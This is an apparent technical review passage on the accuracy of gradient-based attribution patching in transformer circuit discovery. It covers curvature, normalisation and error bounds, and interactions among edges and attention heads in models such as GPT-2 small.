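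By the definition of exact effect used here, the gradient is right in Edin and colleagues' example, because removing either token alone has no effect and the estimate is zero. They treat the vanishing gradient as an underestimate of the token's importance. The error arises when both scores change, which is clearer if the third token has a little weight, so that the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The output is then 0.98, and the gradient with respect to either of the first two scores is 0.49 × 0.02, or 0.0098. Lowering one of these scores by 5 reduces the output by 0.019, less than the linear estimate of 0.049. Lowering both by 5 reduces the output by 0.732, far more than the estimate of 0.098.

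This matters even when one ablates a single edge. An edge into a head's query input can change every score the head computes, and an edge into its key input can change the scores of several tokens at once. If ablating the edge lowers the scores of both similar tokens, its exact effect includes the full fall of 0.732, and its estimate is a false negative. If the edge affects only one of them, the exact effect is small, like the estimate. Edin and colleagues note that whether to estimate the individual or the joint effect depends on which scores the intervention would change, and they admit that their method assumes it changes all the interacting ones.

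To see how often real models meet these conditions, Edin and colleagues took the 1% of attention weights that mattered most to the output, kept the cases in which at least two tokens had a weight above 0.01, and checked whether the values of $g$ for those tokens were nearly equal. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2 1B, on a fact-checking dataset, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had more effect than the sum of ablating them separately. These counts show that the mechanism is common, but the thresholds are arbitrary, chosen only to get a countable set of cases. A model evaluates a very large number of attention patterns per input, so the counts do not give the share of edges that the problem affects.

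### Rescaling by normalisation layers

Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before a component reads it. Ablating one contribution can shrink the stream, and the division then amplifies everything that remains. Edin and colleagues credit Rushing and Nanda with identifying this as a form of self-repair.

A two-dimensional stream is enough to show the effect on the estimate. Suppose the normalisation divides the stream by its length, and the metric is the first coordinate of the result. The clean stream (3, 4) has length 5, so the metric is 0.6. The second-to-last column of the table uses the full gradient, and the last column holds the divisor fixed at 5, as Nanda's implementation does.

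| Stream after ablation | Exact effect | Estimate, full gradient | Estimate, fixed divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | −0.357 | −0.256 | −0.4 |
| (3, 1) | +0.349 | +0.288 | 0 |
| (−4, 3) | −1.4 | −0.8 | −1.4 |

An ablation that changes the stream to (1, 4) shortens it to 4.12, so the normalisation scales up what is left by about 21%. The full gradient includes this compensation but gets its size wrong, because the compensation changes as the stream gets shorter. The estimate with a fixed divisor leaves the compensation out and is therefore too large. When the ablation changes only the second coordinate, the metric rises only because the stream gets shorter. In that case the full gradient comes fairly close to the exact effect, while the fixed-divisor estimate gives a false negative.

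In the last row, the ablation replaces the whole stream with another of equal length. The divisor is 5 before and after, so holding it fixed makes the estimate exact, while using the full gradient misses more than 40% of the effect. This is why Nanda recommends a fixed divisor for patches to the whole stream. Kramár and colleagues find this plausible, since clean and patched streams tend to have similar lengths but may point in quite different directions.

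Edin and colleagues prefer a fixed divisor for a different reason, arguing that ordinary gradients underestimate a component's importance because they include the compensation. But the exact effect also includes the compensation, so a fixed divisor adds its own error when predicting the result of an ablation that changes the stream's length. It may still be the better choice for measuring what a component contributed before rescaling.

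### Changes too large for a local expansion

An expansion uses only local information about the clean run, so it can be inaccurate on any curve if the ablation moves far enough from that run. Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the curve. Edin and colleagues give an example in which it is exactly twice the true effect. An input *X* = 3 produces a query 4*X* = 12 and a key 5*X* = 15, whose product is 180. Setting *X* to zero therefore reduces the product by 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120, so the linear estimate for a change of 3 is 360. Setting either factor to zero would remove the whole product, and the linear estimate includes that loss once for each factor.

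The usual edge graph avoids this double counting at the receiving head, since an edge into the query leaves the key unchanged. It can still occur further downstream, when an edge changes a component whose output feeds both the query and the key of a later head. The excess is also much smaller when the edge supplies only part of each factor. If the edge supplies a tenth of the query and a tenth of the key, removing it reduces the product from 180 to 145.8. The exact fall is 34.2 and the estimate is 36, about 5% too high.

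The activation function in an MLP can even give the estimate the wrong sign. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies its input *z* by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. As *z* increases from very negative values, the function starts near zero, dips slightly below it, then rises. At *z* = −1 its value is −0.159 and its slope is −0.083. If an ablation moves the neuron's input from −1 to 1, the output rises to 0.841, an increase of exactly 1. The linear estimate predicts a fall of 0.167 because GELU slopes downwards at the starting point.

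Zhang and Wang found a serious false negative on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Head 11 in layer 4, which helps to detect the repeated name, had an exact effect of 0.765 but an estimate of only 0.174. It ranked 7th of 144 heads by exact effect and 27th by estimate, so a circuit made of the top 20 heads by estimate would have omitted it. Zhang and Wang report that such underestimates are typical of heads with large clean activations that change a lot when the names are swapped. Adding the quadratic term raised the estimate to 0.404, which recovered 0.230 of the missing 0.591. The other 0.361 comes from higher-order terms.

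On the same task in Pythia-410M, adding the quadratic term raised the average error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang measured this error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. A quadratic curve matches the metric better than a line near the clean run, but farther away its error can grow faster. Zhang and Wang say this was the only setting they tested in which the change was too large for the expansion.

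The size of the patched unit matters for the same reason. In Pythia-410M, the median relative error was 4.1% for attention heads and 45.4% for the whole residual stream. An edge carries the output of one component, so its error is probably closer to a head's than to the whole stream's. The error may be larger for edges from MLPs, because an MLP's output can be a large part of the stream.

### Curvature of the unit and of the network

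These mechanisms can act in the component that receives the change or anywhere after it. Zhang and Wang conclude that the dominant error comes from the downstream network, not from the local curvature of the patched unit. If they are right, looking at a unit's activation function will not reveal whether its estimate is reliable.

Their evidence concerns individual MLP neurons. For a neuron with input *z* and activation function *f*, they compared the local curvature |*f″*(*z*)| with the curvature of the metric with respect to *z*, which depends on everything between the neuron and the output. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. When they used ½*f″*(*z*)*δ*² as a correction, where *δ* is the change in *z*, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction.

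They say the comparison covers three model families. The models were probably GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, which they used for their other results on neuron inputs, but these belong to only two families. They sampled 256 neurons per layer, generally on 20 factual prompts. To corrupt each prompt, they replaced one token with a random one, and their metric was the log-probability of the correct answer.

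These figures do not separate the unit's curvature from the network's as cleanly as the conclusion suggests. Let *h* be the function that turns the neuron's output into the metric, so that *m* = *h*(*f*(*z*)). The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{d^2 m}{dz^2} = h''\big(f(z)\big)\, f'(z)^2 + h'\big(f(z)\big)\, f''(z)$$

The first term comes from downstream curvature. The second is the local curvature *f″* multiplied by *h′*, the sensitivity of the metric to the neuron's output. Zhang and Wang's "network curvature" contains both terms. Two neurons with the same *f″* can have very different values of *h′*, and this difference alone could produce a wide range of ratios and a correlation near zero.

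Their local correction, as printed, also leaves out *h′*. In the GELU example, suppose that everything downstream is linear and that the metric rises by 0.05 for each unit of the neuron's output. The exact effect is then 0.05 and the linear estimate is −0.008. The printed correction adds 0.484, which gives an error of about 850%. With *h′* included, the correction is 0.024 and the estimate becomes 0.016, which is still too low but closer to the exact effect than the linear estimate. An error above 750% may therefore come more from the missing factor than from any weakness of local curvature as an explanation.

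Other measurements by Zhang and Wang suggest that a neuron's own activation function is a large source of the estimate's error. The exact effect is the same whether one replaces a neuron's input or its output, but only the estimate taken at the input has to linearise the activation function. The median error was 35.4% at the input and 6.2% at the output in Pythia-2.8B, and 35.2% and 4.3% in Pythia-410M. Kramár and colleagues had chosen to work with neuron outputs because the metric is more linear in them.

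The last layer of Pythia-410M gives a similar result. Only the final normalisation and a linear map lie between its neurons' outputs and the logits, so there is little downstream curvature, but the error at the neurons' inputs was still 33.3% when the metric was a raw logit. It rose to 40.9% with log-probability, which adds the curvature of the final softmax. If the downstream path were fully linear, *h″* would be zero and the local term would be the only source of curvature. Zhang and Wang draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that local curvature should matter little because most of the downstream path is linear.

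Their conclusion is better supported for attention heads. A head's output has no activation function of its own and first passes through a linear projection, so any error in its estimate must arise later in the network. Their tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters also show that adding the full quadratic term usually improves the estimate. These results support using the whole network's curvature in larger models too, but they do not show how much of the error arises in the unit and how much arises after it.

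Zhang and Wang did not make the local comparison for edges. The estimate for an edge uses the gradient at the receiving component's input, so it linearises that component as well as everything after it. Patching an edge into an MLP is like patching the inputs of all its neurons at once, so the error can come from the MLP's own activation functions even when the rest of the network responds almost linearly.

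## Bounding the remainder for a single edge

We can limit the remainder using how much the gradient changes as *v*'s input moves from its clean value to its ablated one, without knowing which part of the network causes the remainder. If the gradient barely changes, its clean value describes the whole move and the linear estimate is close. A few lines of calculus turn this into an inequality, but the inequality contains a constant that is hard to find, and safe values for it can put the limit far above the actual error.

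### A limit from the change in the gradient

For one edge, write *r* for the clean input to *v*, *F* for the metric as a function of that input, and *δ* for the change that the ablation causes. As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the point *r* + *tδ* moves along a straight segment from the clean input to the ablated one. The exact effect is the integral of the slope along this segment, and the linear estimate uses the clean slope throughout. The remainder *R* is the difference:

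$$R = \int_0^1 \delta^\top \big[\nabla F(r + t\delta) - \nabla F(r)\big]\, dt$$

Now suppose that the gradient changes at a rate of at most *L* along the segment. After a distance of *t*‖*δ*‖, it then differs from the clean gradient by at most *Lt*‖*δ*‖. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. The size of the integrand is at most *Lt*‖*δ*‖², and the integral of *t* from 0 to 1 is ½, so

$$|R| \le \frac{L}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

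Halving the change in the input cuts this limit to a quarter if *L* stays the same. For a smooth function, *L* can always be the largest curvature on the segment, because curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes.

In the two-edge tanh example, ablating one edge moves the component's input from 3 to 1.5. The exact effect is −0.0899 and the linear estimate is −0.0148, so the size of the remainder is 0.0751. The table gives three valid choices of *L*.

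| Source of *L* | *L* | Limit on the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature of tanh anywhere | 0.770 | 0.866 |
| Largest curvature between 1.5 and 3 | 0.327 | 0.368 |
| Largest average rate of change, starting from the clean input | 0.114 | 0.128 |

The curvature of tanh peaks at an input of about 0.66, which this ablation never reaches, so the global bound is more than 11 times the actual remainder. Considering only the segment reduces this to about 5 times. The last row compares each gradient only with the clean one, which is all the derivation requires. The slope rises from 0.0099 to 0.1807 over a distance of 1.5, increasingly fast towards the ablated end, so its average rate of increase over the whole segment is the smallest valid *L*. Even this bound is almost 9 times the linear estimate. It also requires the gradient at the ablated input, and a run that reaches that input already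 gives the exact effect.

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove the curvature version in *GAUGE* for classifiers that combine images, text and tables. In their proof, the remainder is exactly half the curvature along *δ* at some point on the segment, times the squared size of the change. In the tanh example that point is an input of about 2.38, where the curvature is only 0.067. The inequality is loose because the point isn't known in advance, so it uses the point where the curvature is largest.

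The limit is sometimes tighter. For the GELU neuron whose input moves from −1 to 1, the estimate has the wrong sign and the remainder is 1.167. GELU's curvature never exceeds 0.798, so even the global limit is only 1.60.

A small change does not guarantee a small error, because *L* may be large. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025), which alters a network's internal features to detect unfamiliar inputs, uses the same inequality and concludes that the first-order approximation is highly accurate when the alteration touches few features, but that conclusion also requires a value for *L*. The size of a change depends on how the network scales its hidden units. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, uses the fact that in some networks one can multiply a hidden unit's output by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing what the network computes. The same ablation then has a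 *δ* ten times as large and an *L* one hundredth as large, so the limit on the error stays the same.

### Separating out the quadratic term

The basic inequality treats all of the remainder as unknown. But one can calculate the quadratic term, ½*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*, from the clean run, which leaves only the cubic remainder Φ. Zhang and Wang limit Φ by assuming that the Hessian changes at a rate of at most *L*₃ along the segment:

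$$\|H(r + t\delta) - H(r)\| \le L_3\, t\,\|\delta\|$$

The norm on the left measures the largest effect that the difference between the two matrices can have on a vector of length 1. Taylor's theorem gives the cubic remainder as an integral, in which changes in curvature near the clean end count for more because they affect the slope for the rest of the way:

$$\Phi(\delta) = \int_0^1 (1 - t)\, \delta^\top \big[H(r + t\delta) - H(r)\big]\, \delta \; dt$$

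The size of the integrand is at most *L*₃*t*(1 − *t*)‖*δ*‖³. Since *t*(1 − *t*) integrates to ⅙,

$$|\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3}{6}\,\|\delta\|^3$$

This limit shrinks with the cube of the change's size, while the quadratic term shrinks with the square. For a small enough change, the quadratic term therefore makes up nearly all of the remainder, unless the curvature along *δ* is zero at the clean input.

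Zhang and Wang turn this into a relative measure, the reliability score, which divides the size of the quadratic term by the size of the linear estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

The score's denominator is the estimate because computing the exact effect would require activation patching. Calculating the score requires the gradient and the product *Hδ*, which a second backward pass can compute without constructing the full Hessian. If the score is far below 1, the largest omitted term is small relative to the estimate. If it is near 1, that term is about as large as the estimate and could cancel it.

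To turn the score into an error bound, let *α* be the limit on the cubic remainder divided by the size of the quadratic term, so that *α* = *L*₃‖*δ*‖³ / (3|*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*|). The remainder is the quadratic term plus Φ, so its size can differ from the size of the quadratic term by at most |Φ|. Dividing everything by the linear estimate gives

$$(1 - \alpha)\,\tilde R \;\le\; \frac{|R|}{|\hat\Delta|} \;\le\; (1 + \alpha)\,\tilde R$$

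If *α* is below 1, the inequality gives both a minimum and a maximum for the estimate's relative error. If *α* is 1 or more, the lower bound is zero or negative, so only the upper bound is useful.

The tanh example shows both cases. If the ablation lowers the component's input by only 0.15, from 3 to 2.85, the score is 0.149 and *α* is 0.115. The relative error must lie between 13.2% and 16.6%, and its true value is 16.5%. With the original change of 1.5, the score rises to 1.49 and *α* to 5.2. The error could be up to 928% of the estimate, and its true value is 508%. The quadratic term is −0.0221, and the cubic remainder is more than twice as large in magnitude, at −0.0530. Adding the size of the quadratic term to the limit on the cubic remainder gives a bound of 0.137, slightly worse than the 0.128 from the basic inequality. Separating the terms therefore helps only if the change is small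 enough.

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, the false negative on the IOI task, is a real case with a large *α*. Zhang and Wang report a score of 1.32 for it, but the error is 3.4 times the estimate. The inequality allows an error that large only if *α* is at least 1.57. The score correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable, but it greatly underestimates the error.

The score is undefined when the linear estimate is zero, as it is for every edge when the metric is KL divergence at the clean run. Zhang and Wang recommend the absolute limits in that case. When the estimate is close to zero, the score can be very large even if the remainder is too small to matter.

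### Testing the cubic limit

Zhang and Wang tested the bound on Φ for the attention heads of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, using 20 prompts for each model. For each head and prompt, they computed the product of the Hessian and *δ* at the clean activation, at the patched activation and halfway between. They used the larger of the two rates of change between neighbouring points as their estimate of *L*₃. They then compared the bound with the actual cubic remainder, which they got by patching the head and subtracting the linear estimate and the quadratic term from the measured effect.

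| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Head–prompt pairs | 2,877 | 4,152 |
| Pairs for which the limit held | 82.4% | 95.0% |
| Median size of the change, ‖*δ*‖ | 0.73 | 4.81 |
| Median estimate of *L*₃ | 0.0014 | 0.0002 |
| Median limit on the cubic remainder | 0.000108 | 0.00403 |
| Median cubic remainder | 0.000018 | 0.00035 |
| Median ratio of limit to remainder | 3.4 | 7.6 |

The limit held more often in Gemma even though the changes were much larger. It was also looser there, so it could still hold with a larger underestimate of *L*₃.

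The inequality is a theorem, so the limit can't fail if *L*₃ is correct. The 507 failures in GPT-2 must therefore come from estimates of *L*₃ that were too small, or from rounding. Zhang and Wang describe their estimate as a lower bound on the true *L*₃ because they probed the Hessian in only one direction. That can't explain a failure, because the formula for Φ uses only changes along *δ*, the direction they probed. But they also sampled only three points on the segment, which could miss most of the curvature. Suppose a later head switches its attention from one token to another a quarter of the way along the segment. Most of the curvature lies close to the switch, and all three sampled points may fall on flat stretches on either side. The estimate of *L*₃, and therefore the limit, would then be near zero, while the actual cubic remainder could be large.

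Rounding may also contribute, since the typical remainder in GPT-2 is tiny and Zhang and Wang used lower numerical precision for some of the calculations.

They say that the GPT-2 failures are concentrated in layer 0, where the median estimate of *L*₃ is 0.065, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 in the middle layers. They suggest that the Hessian changes more sharply near the embeddings. This can explain only some of the failures. Layer 0 has 12 heads and therefore at most 240 head–prompt pairs, so at least 267 of the 507 failures, or about 10% of the pairs in later layers, occurred outside layer 0.

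The test supports the theory but does not provide a practical error bar. Estimating *L*₃ requires running the model with the head fully patched, and that run gives the exact effect. The two extra Hessian products away from the clean activation then only bound an error that one could already calculate. Zhang and Wang do not propose computing *L*₃ in routine use, and their reliability score does not include it.

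The 82% and 95% figures also come from tests on heads. They may not hold for edges, because *L*₃ for an edge has to account for the curvature of the receiving component as well.

### One segment, one dataset or every input

Each limit so far applies to a single segment, meaning one edge, one prompt pair, one replacement value and one metric. Changing any of them can change *L*. Given a valid limit for every pair in a dataset, the largest one holds for that edge across the whole dataset, but it may be very loose for most pairs. In GPT-2, the largest estimate of *L*₃ was 4.917, about 3,500 times the median, and the ratio in Gemma was nearly the same. Using the largest value for every head and prompt would make the typical limit thousands of times larger than necessary.

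The error in an edge's average effect over the dataset is at most the average of the bounds for individual prompts. It may be much smaller, because positive and negative remainders cancel. Neither the individual bounds nor the bound on the average applies to prompts outside the dataset.

Extending a result to new prompts means treating the dataset as a random sample and accepting some probability of failure. Asiaee gives a guarantee of this kind for a network in which some units have been replaced by constants or by linear functions of other units. The margin is the gap between the original network's highest and second-highest logits. For any positive number ε, the modified network can choose a different answer only if the margin is at most 2ε or some logit has moved by more than ε. The probability of disagreement is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of these two events. If the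 margin is always at least 1 and the mean squared change in the logits is 0.01, the two networks disagree on at most 4% of inputs, though the guarantee does not identify those inputs. It also requires measuring the change in the logits, so it bounds the consequences of a replacement, not the error of a linear estimate.

A bound over all inputs is harder still. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads at most 1,024 at a time, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and a largest *L* must exist if every segment is smooth. But there are far too many prompts to search, so the bound would have to come from the weights.

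Normalisation already makes this difficult. If a layer divides the residual stream by its length, halving the length quadruples the curvature, and a segment from (3, 4) to (−3, −4) passes through zero, where the division is undefined. Implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, but the curvature can still be very large. A bound that holds for every input has to allow for the shortest residual stream on any segment.

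Depth adds to the problem. Suppose that one layer, *f*, feeds another, *h*. If *K* is the largest slope of each function and *L* its largest curvature, the chain rule gives

$$L_{h \circ f} \le L_h K_f^2 + K_h L_f$$

The first layer can stretch the change before it reaches the curved part of the second, and the second can amplify curvature from the first. Repeating this calculation for 12 layers, each with a slope of at most 1.5, gives a limit about 22,000 times the curvature of one layer. For 24 layers, the factor is about 380 million. These worst cases assume that every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can.

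For this reason, Zhang and Wang do not state a bound that is uniform in depth. They note that combining layers brings in mixed second derivatives and growth factors that can multiply from one layer to the next, so their theorem covers one component, one input and one segment. They also mention a simpler approximation that sums a quadratic term from each layer, ignoring the mixed derivatives and holding later Hessians at their clean values, but they offer it as intuition, without proof.

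Zhang and Wang's measurements suggest that the effect of depth varies between models. In GPT-2, the median estimate of *L*₃ fell steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as one would expect if each extra layer downstream adds curvature. In Gemma, the layer medians stayed between about 0.0001 and 0.0009, with occasional spikes. Zhang and Wang attribute the flatter pattern to differences in Gemma's attention and MLP design, but comparing two models cannot test that explanation.

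### Gates and the sign of an effect

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, use a limit that looks different. They study models that answer questions about images. They split each attention head's output into two routes, one carrying information from image tokens and the other from text tokens, with a gate on each. Closing a gate zero-ablates that route. They call a route's effect positive when closing its gate lowers the score of the model's answer.

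Let *O* be the output of one route and *G*(*τ*) the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output when that route's gate is at *τ*. The exact effect is the integral of *G*(*τ*)ᵀ*O* as the gate goes from 0 to 1, and the linear estimate is *G*(1)ᵀ*O*. If *G* changes by at most *L*_g for each unit that the gate moves, the same integral as before gives

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \frac{L_g}{2}\,\|O\|$$

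This limit contains ‖*O*‖ where the basic one contains ‖*O*‖², because *L*_g is measured per unit of gate and *L* per unit of output. Closing the gate moves the head's output by a distance of ‖*O*‖, so if the gradient changes by at most *L* per unit of output, it changes by at most *L*‖*O*‖ per unit of gate. Substituting this for *L*_g gives *L*‖*O*‖²/2 again. In the tanh example, *L*_g is 0.327 × 1.5, or 0.491, and the limit is 0.368, the same as the segment limit.

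Cheng and colleagues mainly need the sign of each effect, because they look for heads in which the image route and the text route push the answer in opposite directions. An error smaller than the estimate cannot reverse its sign. The sign is therefore certain if

$$|\hat\Delta| > \frac{L_g}{2}\,\|O\|$$

Dividing both sides by ‖*O*‖ shows that the clean gradient's component along *O* must be larger than half the gradient's maximum possible change while the gate closes. In terms of Zhang and Wang's score, the corresponding condition is (1 + *α*)*R̃* < 1.

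An estimate can fail the condition and still have the correct sign. This happens in the tanh example, where the estimate is 0.0148 and the limit is 0.368, so the condition fails by a factor of 25. Even the tightest basic limit, 0.128, is too large to guarantee the sign. Closing the gate must lower the metric because tanh always increases, but a limit based only on size cannot reflect this.

Cheng and colleagues observed that for most heads the gradient drifts roughly in proportion to how far the gate has closed, which fits their assumption, but they did not use a measured *L*_g to certify individual signs. They compared estimates with exact effects on 50 examples from a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in an image. For each example they tested 32 heads, half chosen because the text route seemed to dominate and half at random. The estimated sign was correct for 93.1%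 of image routes and 90.4% of text routes, and both signs were correct for 86.7% of heads. Wherever the sign was wrong, the error must have been larger than the estimate, so no valid limit on the error could have certified the sign.

### Networks with ReLU

All of these bounds assume that the gradient changes gradually. The ReLU activation function, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, breaks this assumption. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the gradient can change by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance, and no finite *L* works for a segment that crosses the jump.

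Shi and colleagues therefore restrict their inequality for ReLU networks to segments on which no unit switches on or off. If the network contains only ReLUs and linear layers, it is exactly linear on such a segment, so the remainder is zero and the inequality has no error to limit. In a transformer with ReLU in its MLPs, attention and normalisation would still cause some curvature on these segments.

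A weaker bound still holds when the gradient jumps. If the gradient on the segment never differs from the clean gradient by more than *J*, the integral for the remainder gives |*R*| ≤ *J*‖*δ*‖. Halving the change *δ* then only halves the bound, unless the shorter segment no longer reaches the jump.

The reliability score has a more serious problem, because it depends on the curvature at the clean input, and ReLU has no curvature on either side of zero. Suppose a neuron's input falls from 1 to −1 and everything after the neuron is linear. The neuron's output falls by 1, while the linear estimate predicts a fall of 2. The score is zero, which would normally indicate a reliable estimate, but the error is half the size of the estimate.

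GPT-2 uses GELU and many newer models use SiLU. Both functions are smooth, so each has a finite *L*. Zhang and Wang calculate that the third derivative never exceeds 0.779 for GELU or 0.308 for SiLU. These constants apply to the input of a single neuron, however, and incoming weights can make the response much sharper. If incoming weights multiply the signal by 10 and later weights divide the result by 10, the slope far from zero stays the same, but the largest curvature becomes 10 times higher and the largest third derivative 100 times higher. With large enough weights, GELU becomes almost indistinguishable from ReLU. The bounds remain valid but may be too large to be useful.

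## Adding up estimates over many edges

A circuit of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small leaves out 31,491 others, and the usual test of the circuit ablates them all at once. But EAP scores each edge as if it were the only one ablated. Keeping the top *k* edges gives the largest total score for a circuit of that size, but it gives the best circuit only if the effects of separate edges add up. In transformers they often don't, so even measuring the effect of each edge individually and exactly would not solve the problem.

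### Cross terms between pairs

Put a gate on every edge, as in the gated form of the estimate, and let $\Delta_S$ be the exact change in the metric when all the gates in a set *S* close together. A second-order expansion around the full network gives

$$\Delta_S \approx \sum_{e \in S} \hat\Delta_e + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{e \in S} h_{ee} + \sum_{\{e,f\} \subseteq S} h_{ef}, \qquad h_{ef} = \frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial g_e\, \partial g_f}$$

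The first sum contains the linear estimates, the second contains each edge's own quadratic term, and the third contains the cross terms, one for each pair of different edges. A cross term is the rate at which the slope for one edge changes as the other edge's gate moves. Ablating *e* alone leaves the gate on *f* open, so the cross term $h_{ef}$ appears in neither the linear estimate for *e* nor the exact effect of ablating *e*. Ablating 31,491 edges together involves about 496 million pairs, so tiny cross terms can add up to a large error.

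Edges in series produce cross terms even if every component is linear. Suppose the only route to the output consists of two edges with gates *a* and *b*, and the metric is *ab*. Closing either gate lowers the metric from 1 to 0. The linear estimate for each edge is a fall of 1, which is correct, so adding the two predicts a fall of 2. But closing both gates lowers the metric by only 1, because it is already 0 once one gate is closed. The cross term accounts for the difference. On a route of ten edges, the estimate for each edge would still be correct, but their sum would be ten times the true effect of closing all the gates.

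Redundant edges cause the opposite error. In the two-edge tanh example, either edge alone keeps the component close to saturation, so removing one edge barely changes the component's output, while removing both eliminates almost all of it.

| Method of predicting the effect of removing both edges | Fall in the metric |
|---|---|
| Add the linear estimates | 0.030 |
| Also add each edge's own quadratic term | 0.074 |
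| Also add the cross term | 0.118 |
| Add the exact single effects | 0.180 |
| Remove both edges and measure | 0.995 |

The linear estimates predict 3% of the fall, and perfect measurements of the single effects predict only 18%. Adding the cross term helps little because it uses the curvature at the clean input, where tanh is nearly flat. The exact interaction between two edges averages the mixed derivative over every setting of their gates:

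$$I_{ef} = \Delta_{\{e,f\}} - \Delta_e - \Delta_f = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial g_e\, \partial g_f}\, dg_e\, dg_f$$

In the example this average is −0.815, while the mixed derivative with both gates open is −0.044. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a similar formula for the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it. The size of this interaction is at most the product of the sizes of the two changes and the largest curvature anywhere between them. Interactions are therefore small when the clean and corrupted prompts are nearly the same, or when the network responds almost linearly.

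The bounds on the remainder also get looser when edges are removed together. Removing both edges moves the component's input by 3, twice as far as removing one, so the global bound quadruples from 0.866 to 3.46. The actual remainder is 0.965. The bound gives no information here, since tanh lies between −1 and 1 and the metric therefore cannot change by more than 2. Using the largest curvature on only the segment the input crosses no longer tightens the bound, because that segment now includes 0.66, where tanh has its largest curvature. If *k* edges push a component's input equally far in the same direction, the bound grows in proportion to *k*², while the sum of their estimates grows only in proportion to *k*.

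Zhang and Wang acknowledge the cross terms but don't measure them, saying this would take a number of Hessian products proportional to the square of the number of components. Their guarantee for a set of components covers only the sum of the separate effects, which is 0.180 for the two tanh edges. With gates on the edges, fewer products are needed than they suggest, because one product gives the cross terms between one edge and all the others. A single product can also give the whole quadratic term for a chosen set, but in the tanh example including that term only brings the prediction to 0.118.

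Larger sets also have interactions among three or more edges, which no pair reveals. A standard formula defines an interaction for every non-empty subset *T* so that they all add up to the joint effect:

$$\Delta_S = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I_T, \qquad I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |A|}\, \Delta_A$$

For a single edge, $I_T$ is the edge's exact effect, and for two edges it is the pair interaction above. The formula is exact, but it has $2^n - 1$ terms for a set of *n* edges, so it is practical only for small sets.

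### Interactions between attention heads

Researchers have mostly measured these interactions between whole attention heads. Ablating a head replaces its entire output, so the effect of ablating one head alone already includes the interactions among its outgoing edges, but not its interactions with other heads.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used resample ablation on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs in GPT-2 small. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Adding these predicts a fall of 6.19 for all 144 heads, but the measured fall was 3.68. Ablating every head lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The joint effect of the other heads therefore changes sign, since they favor the correct name when the circuit is intact and the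 wrong name once it is ablated.

They also found the pattern expected of components in series. In the IOI circuit, some heads detect the repeated name, and S-inhibition heads use that information to direct attention away from it. For all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that supply it with information, removing both heads lowered the logit difference by less than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. The shortfall ranged from 0.004 to 0.503. Aghilar, Roccotelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, studied ten IOI heads with mean ablation and likewise found the strongest cooperation between S-inhibition heads and induction heads, one of the groups that supply them with information.

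Backup heads are an example of redundancy. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that copy the correct name to the output, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight documented backup heads compensated for much of the loss, as their direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

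Only some backup heads interact with the main heads in this way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 2 in layer 10 had an effect of 0.05 in the full model and 0.31 after the three main heads were removed. But removing the main heads changed the effects of three other backup heads by at most 0.02. A head's label does not reliably predict redundancy, so redundancy has to be tested for each pair or group of heads.

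Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups cannbe found from single-component information in the full model. A backup that does nothing until another head fails can have the same activation, gradient and single ablation effect as a component that never does anything. To find such backups, they remove the main heads, measure each candidate's effect again and rank candidates by how much it grew. The growth comes from exactly the interactions in the formula above that link the candidate to the removed heads.

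They scored this ranking by its chance of placing a documented backup above another head, where 0.5 is random guessing. The ranking scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the full model. Comparing gradient-based estimates before and after the removal did almost as well, at 0.938. The main obstacle was therefore measuring every head in only one state of the network, rather than the linear approximation.

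Normalisation did not cause the redundancy. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their clean values, the documented backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects and the score rose to 0.983.

There is less evidence outside the IOI task. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports non-negligible interactions between zero ablations at two different layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, however, found essentially no interaction between any component and the rest of the network in 99 of 129 transformers that Tracr had compiled from programs. A method that adds up single effects could therefore do well on compiled networks and still fail on a trained language model.

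### A proof that assumes additivity

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, presented at ICML, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model has many sparse circuits for each task, with few edges in common. A theorem in their appendix uses additivity to show that two such circuits must exist under certain conditions.

The proof describes a circuit by a mask that keeps some outputs into the residual stream and sets the rest to zero. It treats the whole output of a head or MLP as one edge, so GPT-2 small has only 156 edges. It leaves out normalisation so that the stream remains a plain sum.

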